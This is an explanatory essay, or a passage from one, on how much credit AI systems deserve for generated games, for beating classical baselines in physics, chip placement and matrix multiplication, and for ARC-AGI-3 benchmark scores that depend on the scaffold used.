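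People had less success with Ndengrod. Browne reports in the prize entry *Evolutionary Game Design* that they moved it from the board Ludi had chosen to Yavalath's, then found that it played better on the original board.

Browne gave Ludi a lot to work with, including the source games, the quality criteria and a language of more than 200 keywords. He later called it "depressingly limited" because it could describe only turn-based games with no luck or hidden information. But no one specified the combination of winning with four in a row and losing with three. Classical software can fairly be said to have invented, in 2007, the rules of a board game that people were willing to buy.

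### GAVEL's language model

Ludi altered games at random. GAVEL uses a language model to make the changes, within a similar evolutionary search. Its games are written in the language of Ludii, a successor to Ludi that describes over a thousand board games. Todd and colleagues trained CodeLlama, a model for writing code, on 574 of these games by hiding one part of the rules and having the model fill the gap. During the search, GAVEL removes a random part of a game and the model writes a replacement. The search starts from 14 games that the team kept out of the training data, so the model could not restore the missing part from memory.

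Ludi had strongly favoured games about making rows, probably because its computer players were good at them. GAVEL avoids this narrowing by sorting games into 1,600 cells by their features. It keeps the best game in each cell, so a new game competes only with similar games.

GAVEL first uses quick tests to reject games that don't run, and then games that look badly lopsided when two players move at random. Stronger computer players then play the remaining games to produce six scores between 0 and 1, for properties such as balance, the share of matches that avoid a draw, and the share a skilled player wins against a random one. GAVEL combines the scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score reduces the result more than it would with an ordinary average. If five scores are 1 and the sixth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.85, but the harmonic mean is 6 ÷ (5 + 10) = 0.4.

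Todd and colleagues ran each method three times, with 4,500 attempts per run. The last column counts playable games in cells that no existing Ludii game occupies.

| Method | Cells with a playable game (average) | Of those, previously empty cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAVEL | 118 | 27 |
| Same trained model, no evolution | 89 | 15 |
| GPT-4o, no evolution | 85 | 17 |

GAVEL's lead in previously empty cells is not statistically significant with only three runs. A bigger problem is that every method in the table uses a language model, so the experiment only measures what evolution adds to one. Measuring the model's own contribution would require running the same search with Ludi-style random changes instead. Ludi's 19 playable games can't serve as that comparison because the two systems used different game description languages and filters.

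Expert playtesters singled out YavaGo, one of GAVEL's best games. Players win by making five in a row, lose by making four in a row, and capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. YavaGo is descended from Yavalath, a game generated by Ludi, so part of its design came from Ludi. GAVEL also produced rules that have no effect, such as dice that no move uses. Todd and colleagues say that passing their tests is far from enough to show that a game is interesting.

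*ScriptDoctor* (2025) pairs a language model with automatic playtesting in PuzzleScript, a small programming language that hundreds of designers have used to make puzzle games. The paper raises the suspicion that games from language models are minor variations on games in their training data. This is easier to investigate in PuzzleScript because researchers know roughly which games designers have published in it. There is little such doubt about Ludi because Browne knew all 79 games he had put into it.

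### Doom without its engine

An ordinary game engine stores the player's position, health and ammunition as numbers, updates them by fixed rules and draws the result. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) replaced all of this with a neural network called GameNGen. They trained a program to play the 1993 shooter Doom and recorded about 900 hours of its play. They then trained an image-generating model to produce the next frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. When a person plays, the network uses the frames it has already generated to produce the next one.

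GameNGen runs at 20 frames a second on one of Google's AI chips. A typical pixel in its predicted frames is off by about 3% of the brightness range, similar to the loss in a compressed photograph. Small errors could easily build up over five minutes of play, which is 6,000 frames. Even then, people comparing short clips could tell the simulation from the real game only slightly better than by guessing.

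*World Models* (2026), a survey, presents as a key insight that the network keeps track of ammunition and enemies without being given explicit rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, points out that Doom supplied the rules and states in the training data. Both descriptions are accurate, because the network learned the rules from their visible consequences. Short clips are an easy test of how well it learned them, though, because they don't show whether something the player did much earlier still has its proper effect.

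GameNGen is a worse way to run Doom than the original engine, which ran on home computers in 1993 and followed the game's rules exactly. The network also could not have existed without that engine. GameNGen is more valuable as evidence that a network can learn how an interactive world behaves from recordings and respond to a player in real time. That ability becomes useful for worlds that nobody has written an engine for.

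Google's Genie models attempt this by creating an explorable scene from a prompt. NeurIPS's *Genie 3* says the 2025 version runs at 24 frames a second and stays consistent "for minutes". Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026 and opened it to Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) says it stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, which suggests that "for minutes" overstated Genie 3's limit. Genie 4 also generates sound and dialogue, and users can change the weather or add characters by typing.

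For complicated events, Genie 4 relies on a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which breaks the request into steps, watches the scene and adjusts the plan. Liu (2026) reports in *谷歌Genie 4来了，“一句话生成世界”更近了* that details drift and objects may not persist in longer sessions. Liu also quotes Zhang Junbo, head of Unity China, who doubts that one sentence will produce a game, because a game needs rules, numerical systems and long-term upkeep as well as a world to look at. Zhang's company sells a game engine, so he has an interest in the answer, but the distinction is sound. A player can walk around a Genie scene that has no goal, and scoring would not work if the model did not keep track of the score for more than two minutes.

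### Writing the program on request

A language model that writes a game's code avoids this problem, because an ordinary computer then runs the code and keeps the score. Todd and colleagues mention systems, going back to 2007, that started with a symbolic description and assembled a game from a library of ready-made elements. These systems are only a partial precedent, because they can't go beyond their libraries. A person can now describe almost any game to a language model in ordinary language, and the model will try to write it.

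Recent evaluations differ in how much they give the model. *Spec2Game* (2026) provides a detailed written specification for each of its 150 tasks, which cover 15 families of games. The model must produce a complete project in Pygame, a Python library that handles jobs such as drawing and keyboard input. Some tasks change a game's standard rules, which should expose a model that reproduces the familiar game instead of following the specification. The disguised names in the planning tests served a similar purpose.

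*GameCraft-Bench* (2026) tests tool-using models on 140 tasks in Godot, an existing game engine. Each project has to launch, and the evaluation replays a series of inputs to check whether the game responds properly. This is a stricter test than reading the code, since a game can contain a jump command and still have a ledge that no player can reach.

Neither method gives much evidence of whether anyone would enjoy the result. *AAAWorld* (2026) uses human ratings, and bases its tasks on 1,001 games from the online shop Steam. Raters judge what percentage of the original game's quality the new version achieves. They made 11,794 usable evaluations of 979 playable versions, about twelve for each, covering eight models and five scaffolds. With a scaffold called OpenCode, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on the easy, medium and hard tasks. On the easy and medium tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better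 than Astra on an automatic checklist of features but got lower human ratings, so the checklist is an unreliable substitute for asking players.

In all of these tests, people had already done much of the design. *Spec2Game* supplies the rules, and *AAAWorld* supplies a finished commercial game to aim at. The Godot engine handles graphics and physics. A model can still get credit when it uses an engine, since human developers use them too, but these results are evidence that models can build a game someone has described. Ludi and GAVEL come closer to addressing whether a system can think of a good one.

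### What a claim should say

The phrase "AI generates a game" leaves out what the system received, what it produced and which existing software did the rest. One sentence can state all three, but a system that does two of the tasks needs a sentence for each.

| Task | A sufficiently precise claim |
| --- | --- |
| Levels | Rogue's hand-written generator arranges rooms and corridors into new levels of a game that people designed. |
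| Rules | Ludi recombined the rules of 79 existing games into Yavalath, using a language and quality criteria that Browne wrote, and people added a swap rule. |
| Program on request | A language model wrote the code for a playable game from a person's written description, using the Godot engine for graphics and physics. |
| Frame-by-frame simulation | A neural network trained on recordings of Doom generates the picture in response to the player's controls, without running Doom's code. |

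## What happens when a learned system meets a strong classical baseline?

Researchers who train a model to solve equations, lay out chips or search for algorithms usually report how much it outperforms existing software. That figure depends on which software they chose and how well they ran it. Since 2022, critics have rerun several prominent comparisons with stronger classical methods, and in most cases the learned system's lead shrank or disappeared.

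### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison tests the learned system against the best existing method on the same problem and at the same accuracy, with similar hardware, running time and tuning effort. Accuracy is easy to overlook, because most numerical software can trade it for speed.

Suppose a program simulates a flow on a square grid. Halving the spacing gives four times as many grid points and requires twice as many time steps, so a run takes eight times as long, while the error falls to a quarter. The figures are invented.

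| Grid | Time per run | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 × 512 | 51.2 seconds | 0.01% |
| 256 × 256 | 6.4 seconds | 0.04% |
| 128 × 128 | 0.8 seconds | 0.16% |
| 64 × 64 | 0.1 seconds | 0.64% |

A program takes 0.1 seconds on its coarsest grid, with an error of 0.64%, and 512 times as long on its finest grid. Researchers train a neural network on the finest-grid results, and the network has the same running time and error as the program on the coarsest grid. They announce that the network is 512 times faster than the program because they compare it with the finest-grid run, but at equal accuracy there is no speed-up.

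McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, propose two rules for work on physical equations. Researchers should compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and should use an efficient standard method for the equation as the baseline. McGreivy and Hakim also advise researchers to justify their choice of hardware and to be wary of general-purpose packages as baselines. Such a package gives up some speed to handle many equations, whereas the network needs to handle only one.

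They also want researchers to count the cost of training. If preparing the data and training the network take time C, the baseline takes time t per run, and the network is s times faster, then the network pays for itself after N runs, where:

C + N·t/s = N·t

If a learned system takes ten hours to prepare and runs seven times faster than a baseline that takes 0.1 seconds, it must run 420,000 simulations to make up the preparation time. That could suit an engineer testing millions of wing shapes, but not one who needs a single simulation.

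### Machine learning for fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper available by April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the two rules, two more may have, and 14 passed. They passed a paper whenever they were unsure, so the true share of papers that broke a rule could be higher. Papers that passed tended to claim smaller improvements.

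The pair then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. Five of them show the range of outcomes.

| Learned system | Original claim | Against the stronger baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier neural operator | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Google's learned flow solver | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
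| Learned discretisation | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer |

In its original comparison, the Fourier neural operator took 0.005 seconds, against 2.2 seconds for a far more accurate solver. McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy with a different classical method on a grid of only 7 × 7 cells. The network was still faster, but it ran on a graphics chip and the baseline on a laptop processor. In the ten comparisons they reran, the learned system lost seven times and kept a smaller lead three times.

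McGreivy and Hakim emailed the researchers they had criticised and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven replies agreed and suggested improvements, two added information and six disagreed. In response, the pair changed six verdicts and one rerun. Google's flow solver team had by then tried a stronger baseline, which beat a learned solver similar to its own.

Researchers also seem not to report comparisons that the learned system loses. McGreivy and Hakim found that 80% of the 76 papers claiming to beat a classical baseline mentioned speed or computing requirements in the abstract. Only 8% did so among 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. Someone who read only abstracts would therefore get far too favourable a picture of the field.

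The 79% figure does not describe machine learning in physics as a whole. The review left out weather forecasting and problems in which researchers infer unknown causes from measurements, and its cut-off excludes papers written in 2025 or 2026.

### Graph networks and a greedy algorithm

An independent set is a group of points in a network, no two of which share a link. Finding the largest one can be very hard when there are a million points. In 2022 Martin Schuetz and two colleagues at Amazon tried a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the links. It gives each point i a number xᵢ between 0 and 1, and they trained it afresh on every network to minimise:

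−(sum of xᵢ over all points) + 2 × (sum of xᵢxⱼ over all linked pairs)

In the chain A–B–C, choosing A and C gives a score of −2. Choosing all three gives −3 + 4 = 1, because it breaks the rule on two links. The team reported that the method matched or beat existing solvers and could handle millions of variables.

A greedy algorithm solves the same chain without any training. It picks a point with the fewest links, deletes that point's neighbours and repeats, so it would take A, delete B and take C. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) ran this kind of algorithm on random networks in which every point has the same number of links. The greedy algorithm found much better solutions than the neural network had, and with a million points it was about 10,000 times faster.

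Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that this was a single, unrepresentative problem. They argued that greedy algorithms should do well on sparse networks, and that their own later work on colouring graphs showed neural networks ahead on dense ones. They answered a second critique in much the same way. They may well be right about dense networks, but that doesn't justify their original claim, because they had chosen sparse networks themselves to demonstrate the method.

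Newer learned methods have not changed the result for this problem. *Unrealized Expectations* (2025) compares several of them with KaMIS, a classical solver, on random graphs. KaMIS won consistently on a single processor, and some of the learned methods often failed to beat even the simple greedy rule.

### Google's chip-placement paper

A chip has up to a few hundred large blocks, mostly memory, called macros, and far more small logic cells. Engineers have to decide where the macros go, and a poor layout means longer wires, more power and slower signals. In June 2021 a Google team described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to do this by trial and reward. It places the macros one at a time on a grid. Ordinary software then places the logic cells in clusters and works out a cost, which in later public tests was:

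cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

This measure is only a stand-in for what engineers want, because measuring real power and timing takes hours of further design work. The team claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as people's on every key metric.

The 2020 preprint *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* used simulated annealing, a method from 1983, as one of its baselines. An annealing program starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and sometimes one that raises it, so that it can escape from a layout no single change would improve. The chance of keeping a bad change is e^(−increase/temperature), and the temperature falls during the run. At a temperature of 0.005, the program has a 37% chance of keeping a change that adds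 0.005 to the cost. At a tenth of that temperature, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The preprint gave annealing the same inputs and cost function as its own system, which made the comparison fair in those respects, but the dispute was over how well anyone had tuned the annealing.

An unpublished 2022 study by other Google employees claimed that improved simulated annealing outperformed reinforcement learning at macro placement. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, working outside Google, reached the same conclusion in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023).

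Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the outsiders had not run the published method. They said the outsiders had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip is trained on other chips, and had used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, and half as many GPUs. They also said the outsiders had stopped training too early and tested on old manufacturing technologies. They compared this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They added that a Google committee had found that the internal study's experiments did not support its conclusions.

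Most of these complaints were reasonable, and Cheng and colleagues extended their paper in 2025 to address them. They used the pre-trained model that Google had released, ran 256 processes, doubled the recommended training and added new designs in 7-nanometre technology. They also improved the annealing by running eighty copies side by side and regularly replacing the worse layouts with copies of the best eight. These are the results for one of the 7-nanometre designs, a four-core processor called BlackParrot.

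| Method | Wiring | Total timing shortfall | Time | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours | 8 graphics chips, 576 processor threads |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours | 80 threads |
| RePlAce (academic program) | 6.7 m | 590 ns | 12 minutes | 1 thread |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes | 8 threads |
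| Human experts | 6.5 m | 357 ns | under 12 hours | not applicable |

Across nine test cases, annealing scored better than the pre-trained AlphaChip on the cost function in six and on wire length in seven, but AlphaChip had better timing in most. Cadence's placer used the least wire in eight. Goldie and colleagues had objected to comparisons with commercial software released years after their method. But on a smaller 7-nanometre design, the 2019 version of Cadence's placer already used 13% less wire than AlphaChip, though its timing was slightly worse.

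The cost function may be part of the problem. The human layout of BlackParrot had a cost of 1.19 and AlphaChip's had 0.91, where lower is better, yet the finished human design had less wire and better timing. Among 30 low-cost layouts of the smaller design, the rank correlation between cost and wire length was 0.40, and between cost and total timing shortfall it was only 0.09. Goldie and colleagues accept that the correlation is weak, but reply that many learned systems train on imperfect targets, including language models, which learn by predicting the next word.

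Google also has internal evidence, which outsiders cannot check. In May 2020 its engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 blocks from the company's AI chips. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. The vendors' licences prohibit a public comparison, so Google named neither product. By March 2024 the company had used at least 57 AlphaChip layouts in its processors. This is good evidence that AlphaChip is useful, but it doesn't show what well-tuned annealing would have done on the same blocks.

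*Nature* investigated the original paper and in September 2024 published an addendum instead of a correction. Two months later Igor Markov, a long-standing critic, published *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, which drew on both hostile evaluations. Goldie and colleagues pointed out that he had co-written one of them and worked for a company that sells competing tools. Patrick Madden, another placement researcher, told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip worked, Google could run the public benchmarks itself. Google had reported results on one open processor design and one public contest set. But as of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders and said that the data and code were still not fully available. The classical methods are ahead on public designs, but nobody outside Google can determine which approach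 is better on Google's own designs.

By late 2026, interest had widened to language models that design whole circuits. OpenAI reported in November that its models had improved circuits in its own chip, Jalapeño. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) scored six agents against baseline designs on 33 tasks that run from specification to physical layout. Only 25% of the final digital designs and 35% of the analogue ones met the requirements. Neither result is evidence about whether AlphaChip beat annealing in 2021.

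### Searching for programs with a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to modify them. It runs and scores each new version, then uses the best as starting points for the next round. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the model needs no training on the specific problem. When AlphaEvolve finds something new, the credit could belong to the model, the evolutionary search, or the people who decided what kind of program to look for.

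*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) examines how much the search method contributes, separately from the rest of the system. One baseline asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Another produces programs in sequence, so that later attempts can draw on earlier ones. In every setting and on the same budget, at least one simple baseline matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system, though picking the better baseline after seeing the results slightly favors the baselines. Changing the space of programs being searched affected results more than changing the search method, and simple and elaborate searches did about equally well once that space had been improved.

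Both sides of that experiment used a language model, so it casts doubt on the evolutionary machinery but leaves open how a model compares with classical search. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) comes closer to that question. It took on problems that other researchers had already restated for general-purpose optimisation solvers. Its search included a classical technique called basin-hopping, which jumps from a good solution to a random point nearby and then improves that point as far as it can. With light adjustments by people, the hybrid matched or exceeded the solvers' answers. The best results needed both the learned and the classical parts, so it is hard to call this a win for either.

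### Matrix multiplication

The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be applied repeatedly, and each doubling of the matrix size multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, this means about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. In general, if a scheme of this kind multiplies k × k matrices with m multiplications, the number needed for n × n matrices grows as n to the power log m ÷ log k, which is about 2.81 for Strassen's scheme.

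In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a learned system, searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications, as if playing a game. Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a scheme that uses 47. For 5 × 5 matrices, it reduced the record from 98 to 96. Both of AlphaTensor's schemes work only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

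Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had a 5 × 5 scheme with 95. Their classical search relies on identities such as:

a·b·c + a·b′·c′ = a·(b + b′)·c + a·b′·(c′ − c)

Here a and b are combinations of entries from the two matrices, and c records where their product goes in the answer. The program makes such swaps at random. If c′ ever equals c, the last term vanishes and the scheme needs one multiplication fewer. The program started from AlphaTensor's scheme with 96 multiplications, so both methods contributed to the record of 95. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, beating the record of 49 that Strassen set in 1969.

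All of this work concerned small matrices, and none of it came near the best exponent for large ones, which researchers had lowered to about 2.37 by other means. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 OpenAI posted an unnamed internal model's proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Later that month, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method for other researchers.

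On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a long-standing conjecture that computers could multiply n × n matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries. Writing down the entries takes about n² steps, so an exponent of 9/4 would rule this out.

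No classical program had a realistic chance of reaching this result. A search like Kauers and Moosbauer's covers one matrix size at a time. To reach an exponent of 9/4 directly from a 4 × 4 scheme, it would have to cut the number of multiplications from 47 to about 23. It could also never prove the other half of the theorem, that no method can achieve a better exponent. But the exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices, so the proof does not by itself make software faster.

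### What a losing system can still show

A system may still be the first to handle a whole set of problems even if a specialized method beats it on each one. In 2025 a group of mathematicians that included Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known answer on most and improved on several. The Zarankiewicz project used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve on another problem, filling a grid with as many ones as possible while avoiding forbidden patterns. A mathematician with a good classical method for one of these problems might well beat these systems on it, much as the short Blocksworld program beats every general planner at stacking blocks. But the mathematician would need a different method for the next problem.

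The fluid networks can't be defended as more general than the standard methods that outperformed them. Each network was trained for one equation or a narrow family of equations, and the standard methods could often solve a wider range.

AlphaChip falls in between, because its developers claimed that training on some chips would help with others. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this. On a test design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn anything useful from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's pre-trained model. On a smaller design, pre-training saved little time. Annealing still produced 12% less wire on the large design, and it took 10 hours compared with AlphaChip's 189. Annealing is therefore the better choice for finishing that chip, but AlphaChip's result still provides some evidence that layout skill transfers between chips.

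A fair measure of breadth counts the work people do for each new problem. To use AlphaEvolve, someone has to write a scoring function and decide what its programs may look like. In the tests against simple baselines, the choice of what programs to allow made more difference than the search method. If an expert needs a week to adapt the system to a new problem, and writing a good classical search also takes a week, the system's breadth saves no time.

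## Does a score reached with tools belong to the model?

Ordinary tests of language models also require human preparation, as AlphaEvolve does. A language model only turns text, and sometimes pictures, into more text, so somebody has to write a scaffold before the model can play a game or operate a website. The scaffold may contribute almost nothing to the result or almost all of it. On one set of puzzle games, the same OpenAI model scored 13% with one scaffold and 95% with another.

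### What a scaffold can supply

A model solving sudoku puzzles on a website could get help from its scaffold in five ways, and each one changes what a high score means.

| Help | What the scaffold does | What a high score then shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | turns the web page into text and the model's replies into clicks | the model can solve sudoku, though perhaps not read a screen |
| Memory | stores the digits the model has already ruled out | the model can solve sudoku if it can keep notes |
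| Checker | reports whether a finished grid is right and allows another try | the model can find a solution within the permitted number of tries |
| Solver | takes the starting digits and returns the finished grid | the model can recognise a sudoku and copy it correctly |
| Task-specific knowledge | lists tricks that work on this site's puzzles | the model and the scaffold's author can together solve this site's puzzles |

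Every test needs some interface, so "the model alone" always means the model with a very thin scaffold.

A program that checks answers can raise a model's score more than one might expect. A model that solves a puzzle on 5% of independent tries has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of solving it at least once in 60 tries, and the checker can identify the correct answer. Scoring a model this way is fair for theorems, because anyone who wants a proof can use Lean to check the attempts. It would be misleading for legal advice, because no program can pick out the good answer.

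When a model uses an existing solver, much of the credit belongs to that software, as with AlphaGeometry's deduction engine. But if the model writes the solver itself during the test, the method is the model's own work, even though an ordinary processor runs the code.

Task-specific knowledge distorts a score most when the test is meant to measure how a system copes with something new. For example, the 2026 paper that introduced ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games mentioned above, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

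### Program search and the first ARC contest

ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series that began with Chollet's grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of those puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one.

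Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public contest, in 2020, without a learned model. He wrote more than a hundred simple functions that change a grid, such as by mirroring it or cropping it to one shape. His program tried chains of these functions and kept the ones that reproduced all the example pairs. If the hidden rule is "crop to the largest shape, then mirror it", a chain of two functions is enough. One hundred functions form 1,010,100 chains of up to three, which a computer can try quickly because the grids are small.

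Wind's program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, at a time when GPT-3 solved none. Chollet and his colleagues later found that the contest's teams had together solved 49% of the puzzles, all by some form of brute-force program search. They concluded that a large part of the test carried little information about general intelligence, and designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist such searches.

This conclusion fits Chollet's theory, which attributes the intelligence behind a hand-written program to its author. It is slightly unfair to Wind, who had not seen the hidden puzzles either. His functions covered many rules he had never seen, which is a modest kind of generality, though he had to build it in beforehand.

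Language models have since overtaken program search on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024 to run the tests. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

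Credit is fairly simple to assign here because no solver was helping the model. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, a model taking either test receives the puzzle and returns a grid, without tools or any further scaffold. People can still argue about how much of a model's score comes from training on similar puzzles, since o3 had trained on the public ones.

### Did graph search beat language models?

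ARC-AGI-3 needs more of a scaffold because it consists of games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours, with no instructions or stated goal, and has to discover the rules by acting. The only reward is reaching the next level. Some games use four arrow keys, while others let the player click on any of the 4,096 cells.

In July 2025 ARC Prize released three preview games and invited people to submit programs, which it tested on three hidden games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one entry, a classical search program, in full. The program divides each picture the game shows into patches of one colour and ranks the patches by how much they look like buttons. It stores each distinct picture as a point in a graph, and each action as an arrow from one picture to the next. If the current picture has a promising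 action that the program hasn't tried, the program tries it. Otherwise it follows the shortest known route to a picture that has one. The method relies on the games being deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same position always has the same effect.

These are five of the results in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025).

| Method | Levels completed | Actions taken | Efficiency score |
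| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small neural network that learned which actions change the picture | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Rudakov and colleagues' graph search | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Language model that wrote code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Language model combined with random play | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |

Graph search beat the language models on levels completed, 12 to 5, but scored lower than both on efficiency, which compares the number of actions taken with the number people need. It took about 23,000 actions per completed level, while the language model that wrote code took about 2,400. Of the seven entries ARC Prize listed, graph search ranked third on levels and sixth on efficiency.

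The language models had taken far fewer actions, partly because each one required a slow call to the model. Rudakov and colleagues therefore reran their graph search with a limit of 4,000 actions per game, roughly the number the code-writing model had taken. With this limit, the graph search completed ten levels on the hidden games. The language model had completed five and a program that picked actions at random completed six, so the language model had added nothing visible to the level count.

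This result is weaker evidence about language models in general, because it rests on a single official run of GPT-4.1, which was not the strongest model available at the time. ARC Prize also admitted that brute force could beat some of the preview games, and promised to make later games more resistant to it. The winner was also a learned system, though not a language model.

The full version of ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses efficiency as its main score. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level without exceeding that level's median. An average person would score well below 100%, because many people fail some levels or use more actions. OpenAI estimates the average human score at 48% on the public games.

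### One model with three scaffolds

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, had settled open problems in mathematics, but it scored only 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models and 13.3% on the 25 public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to how ARC Prize's scaffold handled memory. After every action, the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part.

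OpenAI changed the setup to keep the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation before continuing. With these two changes, neither of which gives a model any information about the games, Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3% and it produced about a sixth as much text.

In his response in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out scaffolds that people made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided that testers report them and their cost. This distinction is sensible and corresponds roughly to the difference between memory and task-specific knowledge. The article's headline comparison is less sound, because Sol scored its 38.3% on the public games,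 while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored its 30.2% on the hidden ones.

A third scaffold, Schema, raised Sol's score much further, to 95.35% on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program. Schema checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and the model corrects the program and uses it to plan. Whenever Sol scored below 80 on a game, the team ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result, which accounts for part of the 95.35%. Anyone designing a scaffold can also study the public games.

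GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weights when it scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35%. Schema supplies an interface for running code, a checker for the model's theory of the game, and a human-designed strategy. The model still has to work out the rules of each game, which is most of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure. Both contributed to the 95.35% score, so it would be wrong to credit it to either one alone.

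Adding scaffolding can make a model perform worse. In a contest that ran to the end of June, ARC Prize (2026) awarded first place to Tufa Labs, whose entry lets a small open model called Qwen write and run Python as it plays. The team found that the model did worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. The runner-up's entry used fixed rules that favoured exploratory clicks on small, button-like shapes in rare colours. Those rules encode knowledge of how such games tend to look, so some of the score they earned belongs to the person who wrote them.

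### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model's release in September 2026, gave its score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. ARC Prize had run the model on two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's maker designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

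ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores on the hidden games for each level of reasoning effort. The last column is the difference.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
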